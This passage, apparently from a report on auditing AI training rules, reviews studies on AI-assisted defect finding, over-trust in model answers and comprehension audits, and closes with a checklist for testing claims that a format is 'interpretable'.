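An ordinary program is better still for anything it can calculate. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program that tested research claims against recorded evidence found all 553 planted faults, while AI judges given the same evidence found about 60%. None of them raised a false alarm on 19 sound cases, but a false alarm rate of 5% could easily go unseen in so few cases. A program like this could add up the pharmacy's points for every combination of rules, but it couldn't decide whether the resulting behaviour is safe.

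The evidence on letting auditors ask a chatbot for help is mixed. In a study by Ramler and colleagues, students with AI help found an average of 6.5 planted defects in an hour, compared with 3.7 for students without it. They also raised more false alarms, 5.1 each instead of 2.7. The comparison group came from an experiment more than a decade earlier, so other changes in software testing may explain part of both differences. Broccia and colleagues had students read a specification, which is closer to an audit. They found that ChatGPT made students about 8% worse at spotting problems, though the margins of error overlap. Their students used models from early 2025, and current ones may be more helpful.

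People can still over-trust a better model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to an AI model. The model alone got 75%, so talking to it helped mainly by giving people an answer to copy. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong, which is when an auditor most needs help. In a second experiment, people who checked an AI's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

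An experiment on AI help should include some deliberately bad advice. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes such a design for people reporting illegal posts, where everyone with AI help gets correct advice on one post and faulty advice on another. The experiment should also report how well the AI does alone, to show whether the people add anything.

Auditors can also question the developer's staff. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, development of that work would stop until they can. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for the most advanced AI that requires this, and no experiment has tested their proposal yet. If the pharmacy's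 engineers can't explain why R3 penalises a missing warning but not a wrong dose, the panel will have found a gap in their understanding that a diagram of R3 wouldn't show.

The most useful addition to the four formats would probably be a fifth group that gets well-organised text and a few worked conversations, with the same total reading time as the other groups. If that group does as well as the diagram group, the developer should publish conversations, because people can read them without being taught how.

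### A checklist for claims that a format is "interpretable" or "auditable"

Most claims that a method makes AI easier to understand haven't been tested on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* reports that of 18,254 papers on explainable AI found in a keyword search, only 128 clearly tested their explanations on people. The search must have missed some that did, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Of the 128, 13 didn't say how many people took part. Many used weak tests, such as asking participants whether they thought the method was explainable or comparing it with an obviously bad alternative.

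A reader who meets the claim can ask:

1. **Did anyone outside the project try it?** "Explainable by design" means that nobody has checked.
2. **Were they the people who are supposed to use it?** Results from engineering students don't carry over to parents.
3. **Did they have to find faults?** Ratings of clarity, trust or satisfaction are no substitute.
4. **Are both hits and false alarms reported, along with the share of faulty items?** A single accuracy figure can hide a format that only makes people suspicious.
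5. **What was the alternative?** Look for a good table and well-organised text with the same content.
6. **Could people say which rule was wrong and when it would matter?** A developer can't repair a vague objection.
7. **How large was the gain, and how wide is the margin of error?** "No significant difference" among 15 people per group may mean only that the study was too small.
8. **What exactly did they audit?** Understanding five published rules is different from knowing what the developer rewarded or what the model learned.
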